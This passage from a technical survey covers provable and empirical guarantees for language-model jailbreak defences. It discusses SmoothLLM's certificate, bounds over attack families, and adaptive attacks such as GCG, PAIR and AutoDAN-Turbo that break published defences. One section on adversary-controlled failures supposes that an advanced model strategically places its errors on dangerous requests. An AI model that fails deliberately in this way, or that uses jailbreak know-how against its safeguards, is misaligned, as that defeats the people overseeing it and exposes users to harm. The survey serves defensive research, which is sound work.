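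Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the ASR does not drop to zero at some number of changes. For both GCG and PAIR, it declined gradually and then levelled off. They therefore replace k-instability with a weaker assumption, that the jailbreak still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more characters of the suffix change. Setting ε to zero brings back the guarantee against any jailbreak with that many changes. If X is the number of changed characters that fall within the suffix, then

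α ≥ (1 − ε) · P[X ≥ k]

To choose k and ε, they measured the ASR of known attacks after i character changes and fitted the curve

ASR(i) ≈ a · e^(−bi) + c

For GCG on Llama 2, with characters replaced individually, the fitted curve was 0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013, where i is the number of characters changed. The curve falls to 5% at about 5.5 changes, so Kumarappan and Mehrotra set k to 6 and ε to 5%.

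They apply these values to a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, of which SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random. The probability that at least six changes fall within the suffix is 97.8%, so α is at least 92.9%. With ten copies, the formula gives a probability of at least 99.998% that SmoothLLM blocks the attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe ten copies as typically sufficient for a 95% guarantee, but under these assumptions two copies already give 99.5%.

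The guarantee weakens quickly for attacks that survive more character changes. If it takes ten changes rather than six to reduce ε to 5%, the guarantee with ten copies drops to about 75%, because fewer copies have enough changes in the suffix. The defender can change more characters, but this also damages ordinary prompts. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a common-sense benchmark fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

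For some attacks, no number of changes is enough, because the fitted curve never falls below c. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that c is higher for PAIR than for GCG. They attribute this to PAIR's reliance on persuasive meaning, which usually survives a few misspellings.

### A new family with another ε

If a new attack family has a different ε, the same calculation gives a different guarantee. The table still uses the 240-character prompt and k = 6.

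| ε | Lower limit on α | Guaranteed blocking, 10 copies | Guaranteed blocking, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.9% | 99.998% | over 99.99% |
| 20% | 78.2% | 99.0% | over 99.99% |
| 40% | 58.7% | 81% | 97% |
| 50% | 48.9% | 60% | 45% |
| 60% | 39.1% | 35% | 2% |

Adding copies strengthens the guarantee only if the lower limit on α is above one half, which here requires ε to be below about 49%. If more than half of the altered copies still produce harmful responses, a larger vote makes the wrong result more certain. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a general condition for this kind of defence from Hoeffding's inequality. To block an attack with probability 1 − η, it is enough that

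α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/η) / (2n) )

For ten copies and a 95% guarantee, the bound requires α to be at least 89%. The paper calls the bound tight, but the exact binomial formula requires an α of only about 70%.

Lin and colleagues also measured how SmoothLLM performs against different attack families. AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines several jailbreak strategies, is a different attack from the AutoDAN that Fu and colleagues tested.

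| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, SmoothLLM | Llama 2, no defence | Llama 2, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 95.2% | 8.6% | 49.4% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | 98% | 52% | 12% | 6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 80% | 52% | 31% | 24% |

A developer who calibrated the certificate on GCG would expect almost no attacks to succeed on Llama 2, but AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 24% of requests. This result is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't require AutoDAN-Turbo to have the same ε as GCG.

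The certificate may be too optimistic even for GCG. The theorem requires a value of ε that holds for each prompt, but the fitted curve gives an average over many prompts. Suppose 5% of jailbreak prompts survive every alteration and the rest always fail. The average is 5%, but voting can't stop the prompts that survive, so the ASR stays at 5% instead of falling to 0.002%. The 0.8% measured for GCG on Llama 2 would fit a milder version of this problem. Grader errors could also explain a rate this low, since Robey and colleagues found that some graders count a model's response that the text is garbled as a successful jailbreak.

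Kumarappan and Mehrotra state that a developer must refit the curve for each combination of model and attack. Without examples of a new attack or a further assumption, the only safe value is ε = 100%, which reduces the guaranteed probability of blocking the attack to zero.

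## Treating attack families as a random sample

A developer with no examples of a new attack family has to assume something about how it relates to the known ones. One option is to treat the families as a random sample. Suppose the developer tests a finished model on k families drawn independently from some distribution, and the next family will be another independent draw from it. The counting bounds for requests then apply to families, with each family counted as one trial.

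### Averaging over attempts and over families

In this section, a family's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed. If p_F is the model's true ASR under family F, its mean ASR for a new family is

μ = E[p_F]

This is an average of averages, because p_F is already an average over the attempts in one family. If the developer makes n independent attempts in each of k families and averages the results, the variance of the estimate is

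τ²/k + v/(kn)

where τ² is the variance of p_F between families and v is the average variance of a single attempt within a family. More attempts shrink only the second term, which is usually the smaller one.

Suppose the families' true ASRs average 10%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Seven families with 100 attempts each give a standard error of 5.8 points. Raising the number of attempts to 10,000 per family lowers it only to 5.7, but spreading the original 700 attempts over 14 families lowers it to 4.1.

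Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on μ that doesn't depend on these variances. The k observed ASRs are independent values between 0 and 1, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ average observed ASR + √( ln(1/δ) / (2k) )

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula at all. For seven families and δ = 5%, the allowance is 46 points.

### Passing every test

Developers may care less about the mean than about whether the next family will defeat the model. Suppose they count a family as defeating the model if at least five of 100 attempts succeed. Let q be the share of all families that would do so. After k passes, the exact binomial bound gives the 95% upper limit:

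q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Families tested, all passed | Upper limit on share of families that would defeat the model | Hoeffding allowance for mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 61 points |
| 7 | 35% | 46 points |
| 12 | 22% | 35 points |
| 33 | 9% | 21 points |
| 59 | 5% | 16 points |

A model that withstands all seven families tested could therefore still fail against up to about a third of all families. If it fails against one of the seven, that upper limit rises to 52%.

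The limit also depends on what counts as a family. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a study of why jailbreaks that work on one model often work on others, used 33 attacks. For a model that passed on all 33, the limit would be 9% if each attack were an independent draw, but 35% if the attacks belonged to seven families whose members always succeed or fail together.

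More attempts help only until the developer can reliably recognise a dangerous family. Suppose that no attempt succeeds in any of the k families, and that the developer wants to limit the share of families with a true ASR of at least 10%. Such a family could pass by luck, with probability at most 0.9^n, so the limit becomes

( 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ) / ( 1 − 0.9^n )

For seven families, this is 53% with ten attempts per family, 36% with 30, and 35% with 40 or more.

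The developer doesn't have to choose a pass mark in advance. With 95% confidence, at most 35% of families would have a higher measured ASR than the highest of the seven. This bounds a quantile rather than the mean, and bounding the 95th percentile at the same confidence takes 59 families.

All these limits require a model that was finished before the developer saw the test families. In a leave-one-family-out experiment, each family is tested against a differently trained model, so the limits do not apply directly.

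### Learning from a sample of tasks

A developer who also wants to train on the k families needs a bound that allows for learning. The basic theory comes from *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), which first appeared in 2000. Baxter's learner gets examples from several tasks drawn from an "environment", a distribution over related tasks, such as recognising each of many people's faces. It uses these examples to choose a set of candidate models, from which it later picks one for each new task. For attacks, each family would be a task.

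Baxter's theorem guarantees that the average error on new tasks exceeds the training average by at most ε if the number of tasks satisfies

k ≥ (256/ε²) · ln(8C/δ)

and the learner also has enough examples of each. C measures how many meaningfully different sets of models the learner could have chosen. Even if C is 1, so that there is nothing to choose, an ε of 10 points and a δ of 5% require about 130,000 tasks. Hoeffding's inequality needs 150 for a single fixed model. The larger number is the price of a proof that covers much more general learners.

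Baxter also points out that a low average allows very bad performance on some tasks, although Markov's inequality limits how many. If the mean ASR is at most 10%, at most 20% of families can have an ASR of 50% or more.

*A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning* (Pentina and Lampert, 2013) gives a PAC-Bayes version with separate penalties for seeing few tasks and for seeing few examples of each. Unlimited examples remove the second penalty, but the first shrinks only as 1/√k, where k is the number of tasks. With seven tasks and δ = 5%, the first penalty is at least 144 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous whatever the learner does.

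### A two-level bound in full

A tighter bound comes from Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*. Instead of fixing the starting distribution over models, Q₀, in advance, the developer learns a good one from the k families. To keep the bound valid, they draw Q₀ at random from a learned distribution over possible starting distributions, and pay a penalty for how far this has moved from one fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ,

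L(new family) ≤ empirical L + (1/k) Σᵢ √( [D + Dᵢ + ln(2kmᵢ/δ)] / (2(mᵢ − 1)) ) + √( [D + ln(2k/δ)] / (2(k − 1)) )

L(new family) is the expected error on a new family, and empirical L is the average training error over the k families. Family i has mᵢ training prompts. D is the divergence for learning Q₀, and Dᵢ is the average divergence between Q₀ and the distribution over models after training on family i. The first square root is the penalty for having few prompts, and the second is the penalty for having few families.

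The table gives both penalties for δ = 5% when D and every Dᵢ are zero, which is the best possible case.

| Families | Prompts per family | Penalty for few prompts | Penalty for few families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 22.7 points | 68.5 points |
| 7 | 10,000 | 2.7 points | 68.5 points |
| 12 | 10,000 | 2.8 points | 53.0 points |
| 33 | 10,000 | 2.9 points | 33.5 points |

With seven families and 10,000 prompts each, a defence with no training errors and a D of zero would have a limit of 71%, but a D of zero means it learned nothing from the families. Once D exceeds about 6.4, the second penalty alone passes 100 points. If the distributions are normal with equal spread, this value of D corresponds to a total shift of only 3.6 standard deviations across all the weights.

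The theorem normally applies to error measured after the learner has trained on examples from the new task. Applying a defence to a new attack family without any examples from it is a special case in which the training step leaves Q₀ unchanged and every Dᵢ is zero. D must then account for all the learning.

Amit and Meir used the bound as a training objective for networks that classify handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the labels or pixels differently. After five training tasks with shuffled labels, the network learned new ones with an error of 0.9%, compared with 2.3% for a similar network trained from scratch. The bound's penalty for having only five tasks is at least 81 percentage points at δ = 5%, so the network did far better than the bound could guarantee. Tightness still mattered for training, because using Pentina and Lampert's bound as the objective gave an error of 82.8%.

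### Bounding the share of bad families

The mean is a poor guide if an attacker can look for the model's weakest point. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, note that an average error of 25% could come from a model that is always right on three quarters of domains and always wrong on the rest. They instead bound the share of unseen domains on which the error exceeds a threshold t. (Here, each attack family would be a domain.)

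Their learner chooses the model with the lowest worst-case error over the k training domains. They assume that some model in the class has an error comfortably below t on every domain, but assume nothing about how the domains are related. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of bad domains is then at most

O( (d · ln²k + ln(1/δ)) / k )

The domain shattering dimension, d, is an analogue of the VC dimension, with domains in place of individual examples. It is the largest number of domains such that, for every subset of them, the class contains a model that does well on that subset and badly on the others. A nearly matching lower bound shows that, in general, no learner can do much better.

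For attack families, d could be small or very large. If every filter in the class that blocks one family also blocks the others, d is at most 1. If the class includes filters that recognise each family's typical wording separately, a filter can block all k training families without learning anything about the next one, so d is at least k and the bound is vacuous. The theorem doesn't give the constant hidden in O(...), so we can't use it to calculate a percentage for a particular filter.

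Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, train a model to minimise a chosen quantile of its risk over domains, such as the 90th percentile. Their theorem limits how far the estimated quantile's level can be from the true one, and it has explicit constants. The probability that the level is off by more than ε includes the term

8N · exp(−kε²/64)

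where N is at least 1 and grows with the variety of risk patterns the models can produce. Even if N is 1, this term stays above 5% for every possible ε unless k is at least 325. An ε of 10 points takes more than 32,000 domains. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that a tight bound needs many domains, and they rely on experiments to show that the method works.

### Attacks as tasks

Some researchers have applied these training methods to attacks. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* adds a penalty on the variance of the losses across training attacks, which discourages the network from neglecting one attack to do well on the others. Against a combination of attacks, this raised accuracy over the best earlier method from 3.4% to 25.9% on handwritten digits and from 16.9% to 23.5% on CIFAR-10. *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*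 (2024) uses meta-learning to find features that stay the same across attacks, by combining the losses from a training step and a testing step on known attacks.

The first of these experiments also shows how far such tests are from the sampling model. Each network trained on about three attacks. Three random families would give a limit of 63% even if the network passed the test on all three. The unseen attacks included stronger settings of attacks used in training, so they were not independent draws.

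### Why published families are not a random sample

New attacks often descend from old ones. PGD, for example, repeats the single gradient step of an earlier attack. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* deliberately builds on old attacks, using GPT-4o to extract ideas from a large collection of jailbreak papers and then training an attacker model on them. After one round, the attacker reached a 73% attack success rate against one defended model. If 12 families belong to four lineages whose members always succeed or fail together, the limit for a defence that withstands all 12 is 53% instead of 22%.

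Attack families are also selected for success. Researchers tend to publish attacks that work, and users of JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks, voted for the prompts that worked for them. This could make the test families stronger than average and the limits conservative. But these attacks worked against earlier models, and developers have since had time to train on them, so a current model may resist them more easily than it will resist the next family.

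Attacks also change over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless requests, then tested it on later data. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. *Steering Beyond the Support* also describes real jailbreaks as evolving and often outside the training distribution.

### The case for the assumption

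No bound can cover every possible family, so the developer has to restrict the possibilities. Eastwood and colleagues make this point about domains in general, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats it. Assuming that families are a random sample is a simple restriction, and it gives a number that developers can compute and compare. Even under this assumption, a typical test of 4 to 12 families can't rule out failure against a fifth of all families. Correlation between families usually weakens the evidence further.

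The assumption may also be reasonable for attackers who copy what others have shared. Piet and colleagues believe that most real-world jailbreaks are prompts that people can reuse for many harmful requests. In their data, these prompts changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up by retraining each week on its own labels. The weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests and no human labels after the first month.

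However, the data covered only human-written, single-turn jailbreaks, and Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. They also simulated part of the timeline by sampling prompts from JailbreakChat in proportion to their net votes.

### Weaker assumptions

A developer doesn't need to assume random sampling if the new family is a mixture of the old ones, though that condition excludes any new method. Dai and colleagues cite a result that learning is feasible when the new distribution is a mixture of the training distributions. For a finished model, the ASR under the mixture is a weighted average of the old ASRs, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

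Exchangeability is weaker than independence. It requires only that every ordering of the k test families and the next one is equally likely, so the families can depend on one another as long as there is no trend. The next family then has at most a 1/(k + 1) chance of having a higher measured ASR than all the earlier ones, which is 12.5% for seven families and 5% for 19. The 12.5% is lower than the 35% limit because it is an average over many repetitions of the whole process, including the choice of test families, whereas the 35% limit holds with 95% confidence for the model at hand.

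Bounded drift allows a trend. Suppose the families are independent, but the probability that a family defeats the model can change by up to η from each family to the next. After k passes, the 95% upper limit for the next family is

q ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/k) + η(k + 1)/2

The extra term is the average drift between the test families and the next one. With η = 1 percentage point, the limit is 39% for seven families and falls to about 24% for 24 families. It then rises to 35% for 59 families, because the oldest families are poor evidence about current attacks. A developer with a long history of attacks would get a tighter limit by using only the recent ones.

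A value for η is hard to justify. The share of prompts that Piet and colleagues' detector missed rose by about 0.6 points a month on average, but this doesn't measure the share of families that would defeat it. A new attack method can also cause a sudden jump. Piet and colleagues report that retraining a detector on its own labels fails against completely new attacks. They therefore built a second detector, which extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, attaches it to other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. It missed more jailbreaks overall, but was better at catching optimised suffixes absent from the training data.

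## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Treating attack families as a random sample ignores attackers who study the defence before choosing an attack. Suppose a model withstands seven test families, so that the 95% upper limit on the share of families that would defeat it is 35%. If the true share is 35%, an attacker who tries seven more random families has a 95% chance of finding one that works. If the true share is only 5%, the attacker needs to try 59 families for the same chance.

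A bound for a single attack limits how often that attack succeeds on random requests, but an adaptive attacker will drop an attack that the defence stops and look for another. Bounds on adversarial risk cover attackers who know the model, but only within a threat model that the developer specified in advance.

In practice, adaptive attacks succeed far more often than fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent language-model defences with adaptive attacks. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most had shown rates near zero in their original evaluations. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that a guard that almost always stops a fixed attack can fail in about one episode in three once the attacker adapts.

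### Learning without knowing the threat model

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) examines what a developer can guarantee without knowing N(x), the set of permitted versions of an input x. In the most favourable of its three settings, the developer can query a perfect attack oracle. Given a model f and a labelled example (x, y), the oracle either returns a permitted version of x that f gets wrong or confirms that none exists.

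Their simplest training method uses an online learner, which is an algorithm that updates its model after each mistake:

1. The developer goes through the training examples and asks the oracle to attack the current model on each one.
2. Whenever the oracle returns a misclassified version, the developer gives it to the online learner with the correct label, and continues with the updated model.
3. The developer stops after a full pass with no successful attack.

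Suppose the online learner makes at most L mistakes on any sequence of inputs. The method then makes at most L updates, so it stops after at most L + 1 passes. The final model depends on at most L attacked examples, too few to memorise a large training set. Montasser and colleagues prove that its adversarial risk is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training examples is at least

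C · (L + ln(1/δ)) / ε

for some constant C that they don't specify. The result holds for every threat model, but it assumes that some model in the class withstands all permitted attacks. (They also have a weaker guarantee for the case where no model does.)

### Mistake trees and the Littlestone dimension

The smallest possible L depends on the class of models. For example, a filter might give each prompt a risk score from 1 to 7 and block it if the score reaches a cut-off. The correct cut-off is a whole number from 1 to 8, where 8 blocks nothing.

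An adversary starts with a prompt that scores 4. If the filter blocks it, the adversary labels it harmless, which leaves cut-offs 5 to 8. If the filter allows it, the adversary labels it harmful, which leaves 1 to 4. The adversary then repeats this with a second prompt, which scores 6 if cut-offs 5 to 8 remain and 2 if 1 to 4 remain. That leaves two cut-offs, and a third prompt leaves one. The filter has now made three mistakes, yet all the adversary's labels are consistent with the remaining cut-off.

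These choices form a mistake tree. Each node is an input, its two branches are the two possible labels, and for every path from top to bottom, some model in the class agrees with all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree, which is three in this example. An adversary can force that many mistakes by always taking the branch the learner did not predict.

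Nick Littlestone showed in the 1980s that a learner need not make more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of its set of models. The learner tracks the models that agree with all the labels so far, and predicts the label that would leave a set with the larger Littlestone dimension. Each mistake then reduces the dimension by at least one. The table includes exact values from *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (Daga and Ramu, 2026).

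| Class of models | VC dimension | Mistakes an adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| 8 possible cut-offs | 1 | 3 |
| 1 million possible cut-offs | 1 | 19 |
| Any cut-off on the real line | 1 | No limit |
| One blocked point on the real line | 1 | 1 |
| One blocked interval among 1,000 positions | 2 | 18 |

Cut-offs have a VC dimension of only 1, because a filter that blocks a low score must also block every higher one. But there is always another real number between any two, so an adversary can keep splitting the range and forcing mistakes forever. An adversary can't do this with every infinite class of models. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a filter that blocks a single unknown point. The learner can allow everything until its first mistake, which reveals the point.

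### Why robust learning requires online learning

Montasser and colleagues prove that a hypothesis class is robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle exactly when it is learnable online, that is, when its Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension isn't enough, since thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension.

Suppose every harmful prompt scores 1 and every harmless prompt scores 0 before any attack. Attackers can lower a harmful prompt's score as far as some number c, and can cause false alarms by raising a harmless prompt's score to anything below c. Only a filter that flags scores at or above a cut-off of exactly c withstands both attacks. Unattacked prompts give no information about c, and in the worst case each successful attack only halves the range where c might lie. No finite number of queries is then enough to find c, although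 a developer who knew the threat model would know it from the start.

The same problem affects every class with infinite Littlestone dimension, because any such class contains arbitrarily large sets of models that behave like cut-offs.

### An attacker who keeps the same method

Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect attack oracle is generally impossible to run, even for simple threat models. For jailbreaks, the oracle would have to confirm that no rewording of a request could succeed. Their second setting replaces the oracle with a real attacker that may miss successful attacks but always uses the same method. This attacker can still respond to changes in the model. For example, GCG meets this condition if it uses the same procedure to search for new suffixes against each version of a model.

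The developer keeps updating the model until one version withstands enough attacks in a row. A version with a true attack success rate (ASR) above ε, counted as the share of random examples on which this attacker succeeds, withstands s independent attacks with probability below (1 − ε)^s. At most L + 1 versions ever exist, so the final version has an ASR of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

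(L + 1) · (1 − ε)^s ≤ δ

With L = 20 and ε = δ = 0.05, s is 118. The whole process takes at most 2,478 attacks, whereas testing a single finished model would take 59.

A developer can compute a similar limit for a neural network without knowing L. They give the i-th version a share δ/(i(i + 1)) of the allowed error probability, since these shares add up to at most δ. If the tenth version is the first to withstand 300 fresh attacks, the 95% upper limit on its ASR is 2.5%, compared with 1.0% for a model that needed no updates. But without a finite L, nothing guarantees that any version will pass.

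This bound covers only the attacker used in training. A different attacker, or the same one with a new method, could succeed on every input.

### An attacker who changes methods

In the third setting, the model is already in use. The attacker knows the current version and can switch methods at any time. After each successful attack, the developer sees the altered input, learns its correct label and updates the model.

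Montasser and colleagues prove that the number of successful attacks is then at most L, however long the attacker continues. This is because each successful attack is a mistake by the online learner, which makes at most L mistakes on any sequence of inputs. The result therefore covers attack families invented after the developer trained the first version, without assuming anything about how they relate to the old ones.

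The assumptions about the developer and the class of models are much stronger:

- The developer has to notice every successful attack and label it correctly.
- The update has to come before the next attack. If attackers can make 1,000 attempts between updates, a limit of 20 becomes a limit of 20,000.
- Some model in the class has to be right on every permitted input. If even the best model has a weakness, attackers may be able to exploit it indefinitely.

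The bound limits the number of successful attacks, but not how soon they happen or how much harm each one does. For n cut-offs, an attacker can force a number of successes proportional to log n even if the developer knows the exact distribution of unattacked inputs. For other classes, the proven minimum is far below L, so the true number could be much smaller than L.

Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, lets the adversary choose the original inputs as well, but assumes that the true threat model is on a known list. The number of mistakes is at most roughly

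(L_N + 1) · log₂ G

where G is the number of threat models on the list and L_N is a version of the Littlestone dimension for the true one. With L_N = 20 and 100 candidates, this is about 140. The developer has to see the original input after each round, and a new kind of attack may not fit any threat model on the list.

### Numbers for neural networks

The easiest upper bound on L comes from predicting by majority vote among all the models that agree with the labels so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so L is at most the base-2 logarithm of the initial number of models. For a network with 7 billion 16-bit weights, this bound is 112 billion mistakes. An attacker making 1,000 attempts a second would need more than three years to make that many.

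A small adaptor gives a much lower limit, which would be 80 mistakes for the 80-bit adaptors that Lamb and colleagues trained for safety judges. But this assumes that some 80-bit adaptor labels every permitted input correctly, and the ones they trained had test errors between 13% and 28%. The learner would also have to take a vote among about 10²⁴ adaptors.

Bounds based on a network's structure are no more useful. Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025), in *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, point out that an adversary can force unlimited mistakes on a network with one input and one output. A finite bound needs a margin γ, which is the smallest distance between any neuron's input and the point where its output flips. If every neuron has this margin, the bound for a network with D layers grows roughly as

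1 / γ^(4D + 2)

With a margin of 0.1 and ten layers, this mistake bound is 10⁴². If only the first layer has a margin, and that margin is small, the number of mistakes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) also reports that no finite guarantee is possible for networks with two or more layers, even if they have only a few neurons.

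Calculating L directly is not a realistic alternative. Daga and Ramu note that this is hard in general, even for a class given as an explicit list, and researchers know exact values for only a few natural classes. Daga and Ramu's exact formula for intervals dates from November 2026.

### Defences that can abstain

Much better bounds are possible if the defence can abstain, for instance by sending a prompt to a human reviewer. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, consider a stream of ordinary inputs, drawn at random, into which an attacker can insert any number of others. They count wrong decisions on all inputs but abstentions only on the ordinary ones.

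If the developer knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, the number of errors depends on the VC dimension d instead of the Littlestone dimension. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, prove that over T rounds, against an adaptive attacker, a defence can achieve

mistakes ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

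expected false abstentions ≤ 2T/β

for any positive β the developer chooses. For cut-offs on the real line over a million rounds, setting β to a million gives at most 48 mistakes and an average of at most two false abstentions. Without abstaining, the number of mistakes has no finite limit.

In this example, each mistake narrows the range where the cut-off might lie. Eventually an ordinary input has about a one-in-a-million chance of falling in that range. The defence can abstain on any input that does, so an attacker gains nothing by continuing to send inputs there.

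The bound is less useful for complex models because it grows in proportion to the VC dimension, d. For the linear image classifier, where d is 3,073, the limit is about 148,000 mistakes in a million rounds. When d exceeds about 21,000, the bound is vacuous over a million rounds because the limit is higher than the number of rounds.

Developers also rarely know the exact distribution of ordinary inputs. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, give a guarantee that doesn't require this knowledge for every class with a finite VC dimension, but only against an attacker who fixes all the inserted inputs in advance. Against adaptive attackers, their guarantee requires extra structure, which linear classifiers have, and they leave the general case open. They also prove that not knowing the distribution makes defence harder. For some classes with a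 VC dimension of 1, an attacker can then force any defence to average at least 31 mistakes or 500 false abstentions over a million rounds.

### When an adversary controls the failures

Learning theory often guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε. UK AISI points out that the standard theory treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, an advanced model strategically controls them. UK AISI is concerned with training AI systems to be honest, so the adversary here is the system itself rather than an outside attacker.

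Suppose 100 out of a million requests are dangerous and the guarantee allows a failure rate ε of 0.1%, or 1,000 failures. If the failures are spread at random, an average of 0.1 will be on dangerous requests. If an adversary chooses where the failures occur, the defence can fail on all 100 dangerous requests without breaking the guarantee. An outside attacker can have a similar effect by finding out which requests the defence fails on and sending only those.

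UK AISI suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response decides the outcome. This would not help much against jailbreaks, where the attacker may need only one harmful response.

### Query limits, detection and patching

Average success rates are more informative when the developer can restrict what attackers do after release. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to test whether each defence could be broken, rather than how much effort it took. On a hosted service, the developer can limit the number of attempts, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. However, attackers can get around this limit by using several accounts or developing the attack on a model they run themselves.

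Attackers also need to know when they have succeeded. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Under adaptive testing, the share of attacks it stopped fell only from 94% to 87%. Attackers who saw only the model's output got no clear sign of whether an injection had worked. This lack of feedback helps less against jailbreaks, because the attacker can usually tell from the answer whether the attack worked.

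Detection before the model responds can fail completely. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports an adaptive attack that succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests with one model and 94% with another. The paper's detector flagged none of them, although the attack was not designed to evade it. But the bound for a changing attacker requires only that the developer discover each success afterwards, for example from logs or user reports.

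Fast patching brings a real service closer to that setting. Montasser and colleagues consider it feasible when the model runs in the cloud or the developer can push updates to devices. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by turning observed jailbreak attempts into safety rules in an external memory, without changing the model's weights. The total number of successful attacks would still have a guaranteed limit only if some set of rules handled every permitted prompt correctly.

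Patching stops attackers who reuse a shared prompt after the developer has blocked it. Tests on known prompts are much weaker evidence about attackers who write a new prompt after each patch than about those who reuse old ones.

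## How experiments with held-out attack families are designed and read

Developers can also estimate the attack-shift gap experimentally by holding back a known attack family and treating it as new. Image researchers were doing this by 2019, when most tests of defences covered only small pixel changes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a wider test, ImageNet-UA, including four new attacks, and found that existing defences gave little protection against unforeseen attacks. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) compared 32 attacks and recommended varying both the type and the size of the change.

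### Defining the families

Defining attack families narrowly makes a defence look more robust to new attacks than it is, because attacks similar to the held-out one stay in the training data. For example, TAP adds a tree search to PAIR's repeated rewriting of the prompt, so if the two count as separate families, training a defence on PAIR already covers most of what TAP does.

Two attacks with different methods can also look alike to a particular defence. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, tested AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one, so repeated variations on a question form a cluster. A small neural network then classifies the cluster by its shape and the strength of its links, without using the text. Nayan and colleagues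 held out each of four attack families in turn. AdvGuard caught every attack from three of them and 99.90% of those from the fourth, with no false alarms.

The four families generate queries by paraphrasing, by optimisation against a substitute model, with a trained attacker model, and by mutating earlier prompts. But all four tend to send many similar queries, which is the pattern AdvGuard measures, so they may be almost a single family for the purpose of testing it. A simple outlier test on the total similarity within each cluster, which needs no training on attacks, caught at least 99.7% of attacks mixed into three sets of conversations. A harder test would hold out an attack whose queries have little in common. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that AdvGuard may be less sensitive to such queries, and they exclude attackers who use several accounts. Even if the four families had been drawn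 independently, the upper limit on the share of families that could defeat the detector would be 53%.

AdvGuard's recall on held-out families, 99.98%, was also higher than in most of the ordinary tests, where it ranged from 91.14% to 100%. Unfamiliar attacks are unlikely to be easier to detect, so the difference probably comes from how the tests were built. The ordinary tests mixed attack queries with nine times as many harmless ones, while the held-out test used ready-made clusters, half of them attacks. The held-out result is therefore a poor estimate of recall in real traffic.

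### Splitting attacks and harmless data

Developers have to split the harmless data as carefully as the attacks. If the harmless test cases come from the same sources as the training data but the attacks don't, a detector can score well by flagging anything unfamiliar.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions in which a language-model agent used software tools, some of which an attacker had tampered with. For each session, they kept an application record of the tool descriptions and the agent's transcript, and an operating-system record of actions such as opening files and connecting to servers. They sorted the attacks into seven families based on threat categories from the security organisation OWASP. As a precaution, when they held out a family, they also held out the harmless sessions from the same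 servers and tools.

King and colleagues then compared this design with five ordinary folds, in which every kind of attack appeared in both training and test data. The table gives each detector's AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless case. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

| Detector | Application record, ordinary → held-out | Drop | Operating-system record, ordinary → held-out | Drop |
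|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.872 → 0.689 | 0.183 | 0.905 → 0.733 | 0.172 |
| XGBoost | 0.922 → 0.703 | 0.219 | 0.931 → 0.750 | 0.181 |
| TabPFN | 0.933 → 0.633 | 0.300 | 0.952 → 0.777 | 0.175 |
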